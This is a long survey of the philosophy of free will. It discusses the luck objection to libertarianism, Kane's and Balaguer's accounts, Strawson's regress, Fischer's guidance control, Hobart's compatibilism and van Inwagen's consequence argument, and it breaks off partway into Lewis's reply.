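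Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* quotes a 2000 paper in which van Inwagen imagines replaying a choice. Alice has told the truth when she could have lied. The world returns to exactly its state just before she chose, then runs forward again. After a thousand replays, Alice has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times, counting the original choice. Van Inwagen thinks anyone watching would become convinced that the result of the next replay is a matter of chance. But the original choice happened under the same conditions, so it seems to have been a matter of chance too.

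Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, quotes van Inwagen's summary of the argument, which has three premises:

1. If indeterminism is relevant to whether an agent has free will, this must be because her acts cannot be free unless they, or perhaps their immediate causes, are undetermined.
2. If her acts are undetermined, how she acts on a given occasion is a matter of chance.
3. If how she acts is a matter of chance, she can hardly have free will.

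Libertarians think that indeterminism is relevant to free will, so if premises 2 and 3 are true, nobody has the free will they believe in. This argument does not assume determinism. The story about Alice requires indeterminism, because in a deterministic world she would make the same choice in every replay. Determinism also does not follow from the conclusion, even if free will is impossible. R. E. Hobart argued in 1934 that free will requires determinism, but his argument would not show that determinism is true either.

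The replays may contribute little. Pruss (2022) lists three possible results of a very large number of replays: the proportion of truthful choices might settle somewhere between 0 and 1, all the choices might be the same, or the proportion might keep changing. None of these results would be clear evidence of control. If Alice told the truth every time, we might suspect that something had determined her to do so. If the proportion never settled, her choices might seem even more haphazard. Since no free choice could clearly pass this test, failing it is not a good reason to think that a choice was unfree. The replays do vividly illustrate something libertarians already accept, that Alice might have chosen differently given the same past.

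### Does "undetermined" mean "random"?

People often shorten the luck objection to the claim that every choice is either determined or random, and that we do not control it in either case. These two options cover every possibility only if "random" means nothing more than "undetermined". In ordinary speech, a random choice is also one made without a purpose or reason.

The libertarian Laura Ekstrom makes this reply to van Inwagen by distinguishing, as Shabo reports, two meanings of "chance". An event may be a matter of chance because earlier events and the laws of nature gave it a probability of less than 1, or because it happens unpredictably, without intention or purpose. If van Inwagen means the first, premise 2 is true, but premise 3 only asserts what libertarians deny. If he means the second, premise 3 is plausible but premise 2 is not, because an undetermined act can be intentional and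 planned.

An example from the libertarian Robert Kane supports her point. A man hits a glass tabletop, trying to shatter it, and it is undetermined whether he will succeed. If the glass breaks, he has broken it on purpose and may well be responsible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Balaguer describes a simpler case, a person whose desires always give her choices a probability of at least 0.9999999. Her choices are undetermined, but it would be odd to call them random. Balaguer does not count this as libertarian freedom, because the tiny element of chance adds nothing to her control. The case still shows that "determined or random" does not cover every possibility.

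But a choice can have a purpose without its being up to the person which of two purposes she acts on. Shabo therefore restates the luck objection without the words "chance" and "luck". In his example, Clara can turn a key to bet on a machine that lights up either red or white, each with a probability of one half. A libertarian will say that it is up to her whether she turns the key, but it is clearly not up to her which light comes on.

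Clara does not know that scientists have hidden a smaller device in her head during a root canal. There is a 50 percent chance that it will activate just before she decides. If it does, it scrambles the signals in her brain and makes accepting and declining the bet equally likely. If it does not, she decides on the basis of her own deliberation, which happens to make the two choices equally likely too. Shabo compares the cases in two steps:

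1. If the device activates, Clara's choice is no more up to her than the color of the light.
2. If the device does not activate, her choice is no more up to her than if it does, because in both cases her brain is in an equivalent state just before she chooses.

If both steps are right, even Clara's ordinary choice is not up to her. A libertarian will probably object to step 2 on the grounds that only the undisturbed choice is based on Clara's reasons in the normal way. Shabo replies that Clara has reasons for both options, and that acting on one set of reasons does not make it up to her which set she acts on.

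Shabo distinguishes the claim that undetermined acts *could not* be exercises of free will from the weaker claim that they *are not*, and defends only the weaker one. If he is right, libertarian free will might not exist even though the notion is consistent, so one could reach step 2 without proving a contradiction. But his argument requires that there be no relevant difference between the two choices, and he supports this by saying that it is hard to see what the difference could be. Inferring from this that there is no difference is much like inferring step 2 from step 1.

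### Two event-causal accounts

Event-causal libertarians try to explain the difference without agent causation. They think ordinary mental events, such as recognizing a reason, cause a free decision without making it inevitable.

Kane concentrates on moral conflict. Suppose someone believes that she ought to do one thing but is tempted to do another. She makes an effort to resist, and according to Kane the strength of this effort is indeterminate, somewhat as a particle may lack a definite position or momentum. This leaves her choice undetermined. If she does the right thing, she has succeeded at what she was trying to do, like the man who breaks the tabletop.

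If she gives in, however, she has not done what she was trying to do. Kane later proposed that she makes two efforts at once, one toward each choice, so that she succeeds at something whichever way she chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear what it means to try to make a particular choice, as opposed to trying to make up one's mind, and that trying to make two incompatible choices at once seems irrational. A more serious objection is that the woman's effort can make her choice free only if the effort itself was free, just as the man is responsible for breaking the tabletop because he was free in trying to break it. Kane then has to explain what makes the effort free.

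He answers that our efforts reflect a character that earlier free choices helped to form. This does not account for the earliest free choices, which a small child makes. Kane and Alfred Mele suggest that the child needs only a little responsibility, which can build up over a lifetime. Mele's example is a boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy. The boy seems to deserve some credit even if, until he decided, there was a chance he would take it. This judgment is plausible, but it does not explain how he controlled the decision. If the problem is how anyone can have any control over an undetermined choice, even a little control needs explaining.

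Balaguer begins with a more ordinary case, which he calls a torn decision. The person has reasons for several options, feels torn about which is best, and decides without resolving the conflict. Examples include choosing between eggs and cereal, or deciding at the deadline whether to take a good job in a city one dislikes. Taking one of ten identical cans of soup from a shelf is not a torn decision, because nobody feels torn about it.

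In his main example, Ralph orders chocolate pie instead of apple. Balaguer supposes that the decision is undetermined in a specific way. At the moment of choice each pie has a probability of about one half, and nothing outside Ralph's conscious reasons and thought has a significant influence on which one he picks. It may still be determined that he will order one of them. Balaguer then argues as follows:

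1. Ralph's choice was conscious, intentional and purposeful.
2. It came from his own reasons and thought, which caused it without determining it.
3. Nothing else significantly influenced which pie he chose.
4. So Ralph made the choice and nothing made him make it, which seems to be enough for control.

On this view, indeterminism rules out something that would take control away from the agent, such as an unconscious compulsion that settles the matter, but it does not itself produce control. Balaguer thus reverses the luck objection, since he thinks that a torn decision that is undetermined in this way is under the agent's control.

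Balaguer also answers the example of the pulse in Jane's brain. He assumes that decisions are events in the brain. If tiny undetermined events settle which pie Ralph orders, they are parts of his decision and do not come before it. Likewise, if the pulse's going left is part of Jane's deciding to confess, she does not also need to influence it from outside, as van Inwagen's description suggests she must.

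Derk Pereboom, who uses the luck objection to argue against free will, replies that Ralph needs to cause the choice to be for chocolate rather than apple, and that in Balaguer's story he does not. Balaguer responds that even if Ralph lacks this kind of control, he has another kind that is worth wanting. This response is the weakest part of Balaguer's case. Balaguer himself says that the rational thing for Ralph to do is to pick one of the pies arbitrarily, and many people want more control than that over choices for which others will blame them.

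Still, the description of Ralph seems consistent. Someone who thinks that libertarian free will is contradictory would have to show either that this description is inconsistent or that the control it describes is too weak to count as free will. The second option would mean defending a particular view of what free will requires. Balaguer does not claim that people have this freedom. Science would have to settle whether any torn decisions are undetermined in the right way, and he thinks there are currently no good arguments that they are.

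### Strawson's regress

Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, starts from a person's character and not from the moment of choice. Somewhat shortened, his argument is:

1. When you act for a reason, what you do depends on how you are mentally.
2. So to be truly responsible for what you do, you must be truly responsible for how you are mentally, at least in some respects.
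3. To be truly responsible for how you are, you must have consciously chosen to be that way.
4. To make that choice, you must already have had some values or preferences to guide it.
5. To be truly responsible for the choice, you must be truly responsible for those values too, and so must have chosen them in the light of still earlier ones.
6. This would require an endless series of earlier choices, which nobody can complete.
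7. So nobody is truly responsible for anything.

Strawson uses "true" responsibility to mean the kind that, if people had it, would at least make sense of the idea that it could be just to punish someone forever in hell or reward them forever in heaven. A person can understand this idea without believing in heaven or hell. Strawson thinks people ordinarily take themselves to have such responsibility when, for example, they stop outside a shop with their last ten pounds and have to choose between buying a cake and giving to charity.

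He also gives a less formal version. Your heredity and early experience, for which you were not responsible, made you what you were at first. You may later try to change yourself, but how you try and how well you succeed will depend on what you were already like. In an encyclopedia article that appears on The Information Philosopher's *Galen Strawson on Free Will*, he adds that reincarnation would only push the problem further back.

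Strawson says that the regress argument works whether determinism is true or false. That is right about its general form, but in one version of premise 1 he writes that what you intentionally do "flows necessarily from how you are", given the circumstances as you see them. A libertarian can accept that people act because of how they are but deny that they do so necessarily. Against libertarians, Strawson therefore also needs the luck objection, which holds that undetermined factors cannot help. He raises it by asking Kane why someone whose undetermined efforts improve her character is not "merely lucky".

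Strawson does not infer determinism. He thinks there is no more reason to believe it false than true, and that no evidence could refute it.

Some defenders of free will try to avoid the regress by separating the self from its character. On their view, the self considers its desires and values but has its own power to decide. Strawson replies that the self must then decide as it does either because of how *it* is, for which it is not responsible, or partly by chance. This seems a good reply if the aim is to find something for which a person is ultimately responsible.

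Premise 2 is easier to question. Hartman argues in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson’s Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that common sense partly supports the demand for self-creation and partly contradicts it. For instance, we usually blame a cruel man for his cruelty without asking whether he chose to be cruel, but we may hesitate when we learn that his parents tortured him. If ordinary judgments conflict in this way, Strawson cannot simply rely on them to support premise 2.

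Even if Strawson's argument is sound, it does not rule out everything a libertarian might want. Kane is vulnerable to it because he wants people to be ultimately responsible for forming their own characters. Balaguer's example of Ralph does not require this. Ralph did not create his taste for both kinds of pie, but his choice between them could still be undetermined and his own. Step 2 follows from Strawson's conclusion only if libertarian free will includes the responsibility Strawson describes. Many libertarians would agree that it does, but the bare idea of an undetermined choice under the agent's control does not include it.

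Strawson reports that the argument convinced nearly all the students he discussed it with. In fifteen years, only two rejected it. Both were religious, and they argued that humans know so little that true responsibility might be possible in some way we do not understand.

### Believing in free will without an explanation

Van Inwagen takes a similar position but gives more specific reasons. He believes that the outcome of our deliberations is undetermined and sometimes up to us, "in some way I have no shadow of an understanding of". If God made a thousand perfect duplicates of Jane just before she freely decided to speak, some would speak and others would keep silent, and nothing would explain why any one of them chose as she did. Van Inwagen nevertheless believes that the actual Jane was able to do either.

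When van Inwagen calls free will a mystery, he means that there are good arguments that it is incompatible with determinism and good arguments that it is incompatible with indeterminism, and that nobody has found a very plausible flaw in any of them (definition quoted in Hausmann, 2018, *Some Free Thinking about 'Thinking about Free Will'*). Since he believes in free will, he has to believe that at least one of these arguments has a flaw that nobody has identified.

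He considers whether free will is self-contradictory and rejects that view because he finds the denial of free will even harder to believe. This is partly because we cannot deliberate without believing that we have options. If you are wondering whether to leave a room and hear a click that may have been the only door locking, you can decide to try the door, but he thinks you can no longer try to decide whether to leave. He concludes that someone who never believed that more than one action was possible could not deliberate at all, and would probably not survive long without help.

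This might explain why we believe in free will, but as van Inwagen recognizes, it does not show that the belief is true. Evolution could have given us an indispensable belief that is false or even contradictory. In the end, he keeps the belief because he cannot give it up and does not find it at all plausible that it is an illusion. He thinks every position on free will involves a mystery and his involves the smallest, but he allows that others may judge this differently.

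It is often reasonable to believe in something one cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain. They had plenty of evidence that it worked, and this evidence did not depend on knowing how. The case for undetermined free will is weaker because van Inwagen himself cannot answer some of the arguments against it, and because it is unclear what the evidence for it is.

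An argument that no one has answered can still have a false premise, even if the premise seems self-evident. Van Inwagen gives the example of a fly moving forward at 30 kilometers an hour inside an airplane traveling at 800. It seems undeniable that the fly is moving at exactly 830 relative to the ground, but according to special relativity this is not quite true. Perhaps one of the premises of the luck objection is also false. However, physicists gave up the simple rule for adding speeds because they had a better theory with a great deal of evidence behind it. Van Inwagen has no theory of undetermined choice to replace the premise he would have to reject.

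Many people would point to the experience of choosing as evidence for libertarian free will. Balaguer dismisses this because libertarian free will requires a controversial claim about subatomic physics to be true, and he thinks our intuitions are about as likely to be right about that as about the number of planets orbiting Alpha Centauri. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that we can sometimes learn about the laws of nature from experience. For example, someone who feels herself falling can infer that the laws do not prevent falling.

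The comparison is weak because falling normally feels different from not falling, but we do not know whether an undetermined choice would feel different from a determined one. Van Inwagen accepts that people in a deterministic world could seem to face several possible futures, because they would not know all the causes at work in them. The experience of choosing therefore gives little support to the claim that choices are undetermined, even if it supports the claim that they are up to us.

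An incompatibilist can argue that some of our choices are up to us, that they could not be if they were determined, and that some of them are therefore undetermined. Whether this is reasonable depends on how confident one is of each premise. Van Inwagen is very confident of both. Someone less sure might suspend judgment about whether anybody has free will, or might doubt that free will requires undetermined choices. But denying that libertarian free will exists requires a positive reason, such as the premise that nobody can control an undetermined choice. Lacking an explanation of how someone could is not enough.

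## If libertarian free will fails, can there still be free will?

Step 2, that libertarian free will does not exist, implies step 3, that there is no free will, only if any free will would have to be libertarian, as incompatibilists believe. Compatibilists reject this, so they can agree that the idea of libertarian free will is contradictory and still believe that people act freely every day.

Getting from step 2 to step 3 therefore takes an argument for incompatibilism. One example is the consequence argument, according to which our acts in a deterministic world follow from a past and laws that nobody can change. The compatibilist William Lycan thinks incompatibilists have the burden of proof. But compatibilists also need an account of free will that distinguishes people who control what they do from people who do not.

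### Control without alternatives

Classical compatibilists held that saying a person could have done otherwise means that she would have done otherwise if she had wanted to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) considers this analysis refuted and gives the example of Danielle, who is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father, unaware of this, brings home a blond puppy and a black one and tells her to pick up whichever she likes. She happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, but she was unable to pick it up because she could not have wanted to. Broad's morphine addict raises the same problem.

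Many compatibilists no longer hold that free will depends on having alternatives. Harry Frankfurt gave them a reason in 1969 with roughly this example. Jones has decided to shoot Smith. Black also wants Smith dead and has secretly arranged to take control of Jones's brain if Jones shows any sign of changing his mind. Jones never wavers and shoots Smith for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, yet he seems just as responsible as if Black had never existed. Philosophers still disagree about whether the example works.

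John Martin Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, imagines driving a car whose broken steering would take it right whichever way he turned the wheel. He doesn't know this, and he wants to go right, so he signals, turns the wheel and carefully steers around the corner. He could not have made the car go left, but he did steer it right, which is very different from its going right because he sneezed. Fischer calls this kind of control *guidance control*. A driver who could have steered left instead also has *regulative control*. Fischer thinks that moral responsibility requires only guidance control.

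Fischer calls his position semicompatibilism. It leaves open whether determinism would take away our ability to do otherwise, but holds that we could be morally responsible in a deterministic world even if it did. So someone who uses "free will" to mean the ability to do otherwise could accept step 3 and still agree with Fischer that people are responsible for what they do.

### The shopper and the thief

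Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the account of guidance control. On their account, a person has guidance control over an act if the process that produces it is the person's own and responds to reasons in the right way. They call this process a mechanism, by which Fischer means little more than the way the act came about, such as through ordinary deliberation.

Suppose Rosa buys a $400 coat with money she promised to repay her brother. She remembers the promise, thinks about it and buys the coat anyway. To find out whether she was responsive to reasons, we imagine her deciding in the same way but facing different reasons. She would have put the coat back if she had found a tear in the lining, or if her brother had called to say he would lose his apartment without the money.

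Fischer and Ravizza hold that moral responsibility requires more of a person's ability to recognize reasons than of their ability to act on them. A responsible person must recognize a sane pattern of reasons, including some moral ones. A supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* illustrates this with Matilda, who is enjoying a dance. If she would stop waltzing for exactly $1,000 but not for $1,001, something would be wrong with her grasp of reasons. But she can be responsible without acting on every good reason she recognizes. For example, she might keep waltzing after hearing that her mother is hurt and needs her, while admitting that she ought to stop. If responsibility required acting on every such reason, nobody could be responsible for knowingly doing wrong.

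Suppose that Karl, in the same store, has an irresistible urge to steal and pockets a cheap pen that he does not even want. He would have taken it even if a guard had been watching, his young son had been with him or he had been certain to lose his job, although he recognizes each of these as a good reason not to. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, hold that a person with a truly irresistible urge is not morally responsible for acting on it, unless he is responsible for having the urge.

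Most real compulsions are less clear-cut. Alfred Mele presented Fischer and Ravizza with the case of Fred, whose fear of going outside has kept him at home for ten years and makes him miss his daughter's wedding. Fred would have left the house if it had been on fire. Fischer and Ravizza answer that his fear is strong but not irresistible, so he is morally responsible for staying at home. They add that he may not deserve blame, and that they would not be inclined to blame him.

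This answer relies on their claim that a process that can react to one reason for acting differently can react to any such reason. The claim is doubtful, since a fire might move Fred when love for his daughter could not. They also say that if an addict could resist his drug only because a very strong reason gave him extra energy, a different mechanism would be at work. It is hard to see why the fire does not likewise give Fred a different mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael McKenna objects that the addict's mechanism might just as well be the same one, which reacts only to strong reasons.

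It would be simpler to say that responsiveness to reasons comes in degrees, and that Fred has less of it than Rosa but more than Karl. *The Paradox of Freedom* (Kokko, 2025) also explains free will as responsiveness to reasons, and concludes that people are not fully free in this sense but can become more so.

The second condition, that the process must be the person's own, deals with brainwashing and similar cases. According to Fischer and Ravizza, people take ownership of this process as they grow up, by coming to see that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those choices. Critics doubt that this answers the manipulation argument, according to which a person whose choices are determined is no more responsible than someone whom others have secretly programmed.

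### Why the laws make no difference

The verdicts on Rosa and Karl do not depend on whether the laws of nature are deterministic. If they are, the past and the laws entail that Rosa buys the coat. But if her brother had called, the state of the world before her decision would have been different, and the same laws could then entail that she puts the coat back.

If the laws are probabilistic, the call changes the odds. The table gives some invented figures.

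| | Chance under deterministic laws | Chance under probabilistic laws |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa buys the coat, as things are | 100% | 97% |
| Rosa buys the coat after her brother calls | 0% | 2% |
| Karl takes the pen, as things are | 100% | 97% |
| Karl takes the pen with a guard watching | 100% | 97% |

Under both deterministic and probabilistic laws, Rosa's behavior depends on her reasons and Karl's does not. The probabilistic laws give Karl a 3 percent chance of leaving the pen alone, given exactly the same past. But that chance is the same whether or not a guard is there, so if he left the pen alone, it would not be because of the guard. His choice is undetermined, but he has no more control over it than he would under deterministic laws.

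According to Fischer, the philosopher Carl Ginet has suggested that someone who thinks free will requires indeterminism could accept the core of the account and add the condition that determinism is false, which would make the account incompatibilist. If nobody could have libertarian free will, the difference between Rosa and Karl would remain. Incompatibilists and compatibilists disagree about whether that difference is enough for free will.

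McKenna and Paul Russell have found a weakness in the account that does involve determinism. Rosa is to blame because she ignored her promise. But in a deterministic world, she would ignore it every time if everything else were the same. We know she is responsive to reasons only because *other* reasons would have moved her. An incompatibilist may say that she can't fairly be blamed unless she could have acted on the very reason she ignored. A compatibilist can reply that we don't usually hold every detail of the situation fixed when we ask whether someone is able to do something. For example, a good swimmer asleep on the beach is still able to swim.

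Compatibilists who think that free will could also exist in an indeterministic world have to answer the luck objection. In the probabilistic case, Rosa might have kept her promise with exactly the same past, so it may seem to be just luck that she didn't. These compatibilists have an easier task than libertarians, who need indeterminism to be part of what makes a choice free. They only have to argue that a small element of chance does not destroy the control Rosa has for other reasons.

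### Compatibilists need not be determinists

Compatibilism does not imply determinism, but its critics often describe it as if it did. In *A philosopher tries to rescue free will* (2017), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne begins his description of compatibilism with the idea that "determinism reigns in human behavior", leaving aside truly random quantum events.

Some defenders of compatibilism also use the word this way. In *Free Will and Compatibilism*, Allan treats it as another name for soft determinism and includes the truth of determinism in the definition. But he means determinism about large-scale events and allows for chance at the quantum level, so his position is, more strictly, near-determinism. Defining the word this way is fine as long as readers notice. Otherwise they may think that every argument for compatibilism is also an argument for determinism.

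Some compatibilists think that certain kinds of determinism would threaten free will. Susan Wolf holds that we cannot fairly blame a person whose psychology made it impossible for her to act well. She believes that blame is compatible with physical determinism but not with psychological determinism, for which she sees no support. Kokko also thinks that free will depends on whether there are laws at the level of human choices that would stop people from responding to reasons.

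### Should responsibility depend on physics?

Fischer wants an account of responsibility that works whether the basic laws are deterministic or probabilistic, because he thinks our view of ourselves as responsible should not "hang on a thread". Suppose physicists discovered that the basic laws give probabilities of 100 percent, not 99 percent as they had believed. Fischer would not conclude from this, or from the opposite discovery, that nobody had ever been responsible for anything. He says the news that determinism is true would turn a libertarian's philosophy, and perhaps his life, upside down.

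Fischer calls resilience of this kind a *desideratum*, something we should want from a theory of responsibility, but concedes that it is not evidence that the theory is true. Similarly, wanting my savings to be independent of the stock market is not evidence that they are.

The argument is more persuasive as a point about how we judge people. When we decide whether to blame Rosa or Karl, we ask about their reasons and urges, never about the exact probabilities in the laws of physics. This suggests those probabilities are irrelevant to blame. An incompatibilist can reply that we don't ask about them because we already assume people have open alternatives.

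Randolph Clarke objected that there are other ways to protect our view of ourselves from physics, such as changing our conception of moral responsibility. In *My Way Replies*, Fischer largely agrees, but he thinks there are separate reasons to reject those alternatives and that we have to judge all the arguments together.

Incompatibilism may also allow the resilience that Fischer wants. Steward (2008), in *Moral responsibility and the irrelevance of physics*, agrees with him that responsibility should not depend on whether the laws of physics are deterministic or probabilistic. But she denies that those laws alone settle whether determinism is true, so an incompatibilist's view of responsibility need not depend on what physicists discover about them. *Strawsonian Optimism for Libertarians* goes further, arguing that libertarians can consistently hold that even the truth of determinism would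 not threaten our practices of holding people responsible. Wanting resilience is therefore not a decisive reason to become a compatibilist.

Fischer's account does not make responsibility safe from every discovery. It would be in serious trouble if psychologists found that everyone is like Karl.

### Hobart on free will and character

Other compatibilists are less neutral about determinism. Hobart (1934), in *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It*, argues that an undetermined act would be less free, not more. (R. E. Hobart was the pen name of the American philosopher Dickinson S. Miller.) His main argument is roughly this:

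1. When we praise or blame a person for an act, we attribute to him the good or bad qualities that the act came from.
2. An act comes from a person's qualities only so far as they determine it.
3. So a person deserves praise or blame for an act only so far as his character determines it.
4. Free will implies that people can deserve praise and blame.
5. So we have free will only so far as our characters determine our acts.

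Hobart supports the first premise by noting that when people reproach themselves, they describe their character, as in "How thoughtless!" and "How selfish!" He argues that if an act did not come from a man's character, it would be as if a "freakish demon" had put the decision into his mind, or as if his legs had suddenly carried him somewhere he did not want to go. He also points out that we do not insult a man by predicting that he won't pocket £1,000 left on a table. It would be more insulting to say that, because he is free, we have no idea whether he will take it.

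Libertarians may answer that the self stands apart from its motives and chooses among them. Hobart compares them to the villagers in an old story who nodded at their pastor's explanation of how a steam locomotive works, then asked whether there wasn't a horse inside. If the inner self prefers one motive to another, it has a character of its own, and we can ask whether that character determines the choice. If it has no preference, we learn nothing about the person from its choice.

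Hobart also considers the objection that nobody chose his original character, which Galen Strawson later developed into his regress argument. Hobart replies, "He did not make his character; no, but he made his acts." He compares the man to an apple tree. The earth bears apples by bearing apple trees, but the trees still bear the apples. Likewise, the past produced the man, and the man produces his acts.

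Hobart states, "I am not maintaining that determinism is true". He maintains only that it is true so far as we have free will, and he allows that there may be "slight undetermined swervings". At one point he writes that a person could have done otherwise "just because determinism is true", but he is explaining there that having a power means that a law connects what we want with what we will, and he later repeats his disclaimer.

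Hobart's argument could not establish determinism in any case. It concerns only human choices, so it leaves open whether the decay of atoms is determined. Even a choice determined by a person's character could have an undetermined history, if chance had helped form that character. Hobart also infers that our choices are determined from the premise that they are free, which he thinks we know from experience. Someone who has reached step 3 and denies that anyone is free has given up that premise.

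### Is reliable causation enough?

Hobart's second premise is stronger than he needs. Suppose that Omar's generosity gives him a 98 percent chance of lending money to a friend in trouble, and he lends it. His generosity caused and explains the loan, and we can reasonably praise him for it. The other 2 percent was the chance that he would do something else, not a part of the loan that came from some source other than his generosity.

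The same is true of the other things Hobart wants from determination. We can trust a man with £1,000 if he is extremely unlikely to steal it. A basketball player who makes 95 percent of her free throws has the power to make them, although no law guarantees that the next one will go in.

Hobart's argument is stronger when the odds are even. Balaguer's Ralph likes both kinds of pie, and his tastes explain why he orders pie but not why he orders chocolate. If all our important decisions were like this, they would reveal little about us, and praise and blame would make much less sense. So Hobart does need our characters to make a large and reliable difference to what we do. Probabilistic laws can provide this, as long as they make acts that fit a person's character much more likely than acts that don't.

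Kokko agrees with Hobart that indeterminism conflicts with control to the extent that it affects our choices. But we can lose a little control and still have some, just as a driver whose steering has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing is still steering the car.

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar claim in *Thou Art Physics* and calls it "requiredism". He argues that a person's thoughts and decisions are part of the physical world, so physics determines the future partly through them. He thinks people worry about determinism because they picture themselves and physics as rival causes of the future, so that whatever physics determines is no longer up to them. He concludes that choice, control and responsibility *require* determinism, since nobody can plan or carry out a plan "amid utter chaos".

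A world with probabilistic laws is neither deterministic nor utterly chaotic, and it can be orderly enough for people to make plans and for most of their plans to work. Yudkowsky asks only for "at least some patches of determinism within the universe". If there are only patches, some events are undetermined and determinism is false. So requiredism, as he states it, is consistent with indeterminism even if he is right that the patches are necessary.

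### Do compatibilists change the subject?

Critics often complain that all these accounts redefine free will. In *Another wonky critique of determinism* (2025), Coyne uses "free will" for the libertarian kind and says that compatibilists such as the physicist Sean Carroll believe in it only "in a different sense". Quillette's *In Defense of Compatibilism* explains the complaint with a comparison. Someone could define God as the sum of all material things and announce that God exists, but this is not the God that atheists deny.

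Hobart anticipated the complaint and insists that he means free will "in the natural and usual sense", including guilt, desert and the ability to have done otherwise. He adds that we got the idea of free will from our experience of choosing, so we could not have it if nobody had ever chosen freely. This last argument is weak because people can misinterpret their experience, as they did when they watched the sun cross the sky and formed the idea that it circles the earth.

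Surveys by Nadelhoffer and colleagues provide better evidence about ordinary usage. Their respondents agreed just as strongly with a libertarian description of free will as with a compatibilist one. Kokko also thinks our intuitions are mixed. If so, Hobart was wrong to claim that his analysis captures everything people mean by "free will", but Coyne cannot claim that the libertarian meaning is the only real one.

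The Quillette article replies differently, treating the choice of words as minor and saying the interesting question is which kind of freedom people need to be morally responsible. This is a good answer to the comparison with God. The sum of all material things cannot hear prayers or forgive sins, so it does almost nothing that believers want from God, but responsiveness to reasons does much of what we want from free will, such as explaining why we should blame Rosa and not Karl.

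In Fischer, Kane and colleagues' *Four Views on Free Will*, Manuel Vargas defends revisionism, which separates what people now believe about free will from what they ought to believe. In his view, ordinary thinking contains libertarian elements, and we lack good reason to believe that anyone satisfies them. He proposes to revise the concept openly, keeping what we need to hold one another responsible and dropping the rest. Physicists similarly kept the word "atom", which comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", after they learned to split atoms.

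Fischer takes a slightly different position, saying that he considerably revises the conditions under which people are responsible but not the concept of responsibility itself.

A revised concept of free will can leave out too much. If people who blame Rosa mean that she deserves to suffer for what she did, and only a libertarian choice could make her deserve it, then a concept without the libertarian part no longer supports their blame. Hobart, for example, rejects the idea that wrongdoers ought to suffer simply because they did wrong, and justifies punishment by its effects, such as deterring others. The desert he defends may therefore be weaker than the kind Strawson thinks is impossible.

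The critics face a similar difficulty. Coyne can use "free will" to mean only the libertarian kind, and step 3 then follows immediately from step 2. But in the discussion below his 2025 post, he also says that rejecting free will should change how we deal with crime and punishment. To support that, he needs more than a definition to show that criminals lack whatever control they would need to deserve punishment.

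## Can one deny free will without believing in determinism?

The best-known argument against compatibilism is the consequence argument, which starts from the fact that nobody controls the distant past or the laws of nature.

### The consequence argument

In van Inwagen's *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (1975), a judge need only raise his right hand at a certain time, T, to stop an execution, because that is his country's sign for granting clemency. After thinking calmly, he keeps his hand down, and the criminal dies. Nobody had tied up, drugged or pressured the judge. Van Inwagen argues that if determinism is true, the judge still could not have raised his hand.

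Let H describe the state of the world at some moment before the judge was born, P the state of the world at T, and L all the laws of physics. Slightly simplified, the argument is:

1. If determinism is true, H and L together entail P.
2. If the judge had raised his hand at T, P would have been false.
3. So if he could have raised his hand, he could have made P false.
4. If he could have made P false, and H and L entail P, he could have made the conjunction of H and L false.
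5. If he could have made that conjunction false, he could have made L false.
6. He could not have made L false.
7. So if determinism is true, he could not have raised his hand.

Premise 1 follows from the definition of determinism. Premise 2 is true because a world in which his hand is up is in a different state from one in which it is down. In the later premises, being able to make a proposition false means being able to bring about something that would be enough for it to be false. For example, a man who could have reached Chicago by midnight could have made it false that he did not get there by then. Premise 4 follows from the logic of entailment, since whatever is enough to make P false is enough to make the conjunction of H and L false.

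Premise 5 depends on our being unable to change the past. Van Inwagen considers the conjunction "The Spanish Armada was defeated in 1588, and Peter van Inwagen never visits Alaska". He can make it false only by going to Alaska, because he can do nothing about the Armada. For premise 6, he imagines that nothing ever travels faster than light, but that a physicist could build a machine to send protons at twice that speed and never does because it would cost too much. "Nothing travels faster than light" would then be true, but it would not be a law. He concludes that if anyone can make a proposition false, it is not a law of physics.

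A classical compatibilist can reply that the judge could have raised his hand, because he would have done so if he had chosen to. Van Inwagen answers that the premises are plausible on their own, so an analysis of "could have" that makes one of them false is probably a bad one. This seems a fair reply, because the compatibilist's analysis has trouble with people who are unable to choose something.

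In his 2009 textbook, van Inwagen gives a simpler version. He calls a fact untouchable if no human being could ever have done anything about it, whatever they knew and however lucky they were. He relies on the principle that if p is untouchable, and it is untouchable that if p then q, then q is untouchable. The state of the world ten million years ago is untouchable. If determinism is true, it is also untouchable that if the world was in that state, van Inwagen would write his book. It would then follow that nobody could ever have done anything about his writing it.

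The mention of luck answers an objection to an earlier version of the argument, which concerned facts that nobody has any choice about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample that Thomas McKay and David Johnson published in 1996. In it, nobody tosses a certain fair coin, though someone could have. Nobody had a choice about its not landing heads, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads, and the same is true of tails. Van Inwagen's rule would then imply that nobody had a choice about its landing neither heads nor tails. But people did have that choice, because anyone could have tossed the coin. Van Inwagen accepted the criticism and replaced "no choice about" with a stricter condition, that nobody could do anything after which the fact *might* not hold. The fact that the coin did not land heads does not meet this condition, since it might have landed heads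 if someone had tossed it.

### Lewis's reply

The main compatibilist reply comes from David Lewis, who in 1981 used the example of a vote at a department meeting. Suppose that determinism is true and that he kept his hand down but was able to raise it. If he had raised it, either the past or the laws would have been different. This seems to give him an incredible power over one or the other. Lewis replies that it runs together two abilities:

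- the ability to do something such that, if he had done it, the past or the laws would have been different;
- the ability to do something that would have *caused* the past or the laws to be different.

The second would be incredible, but compatibilists are committed only to the first.

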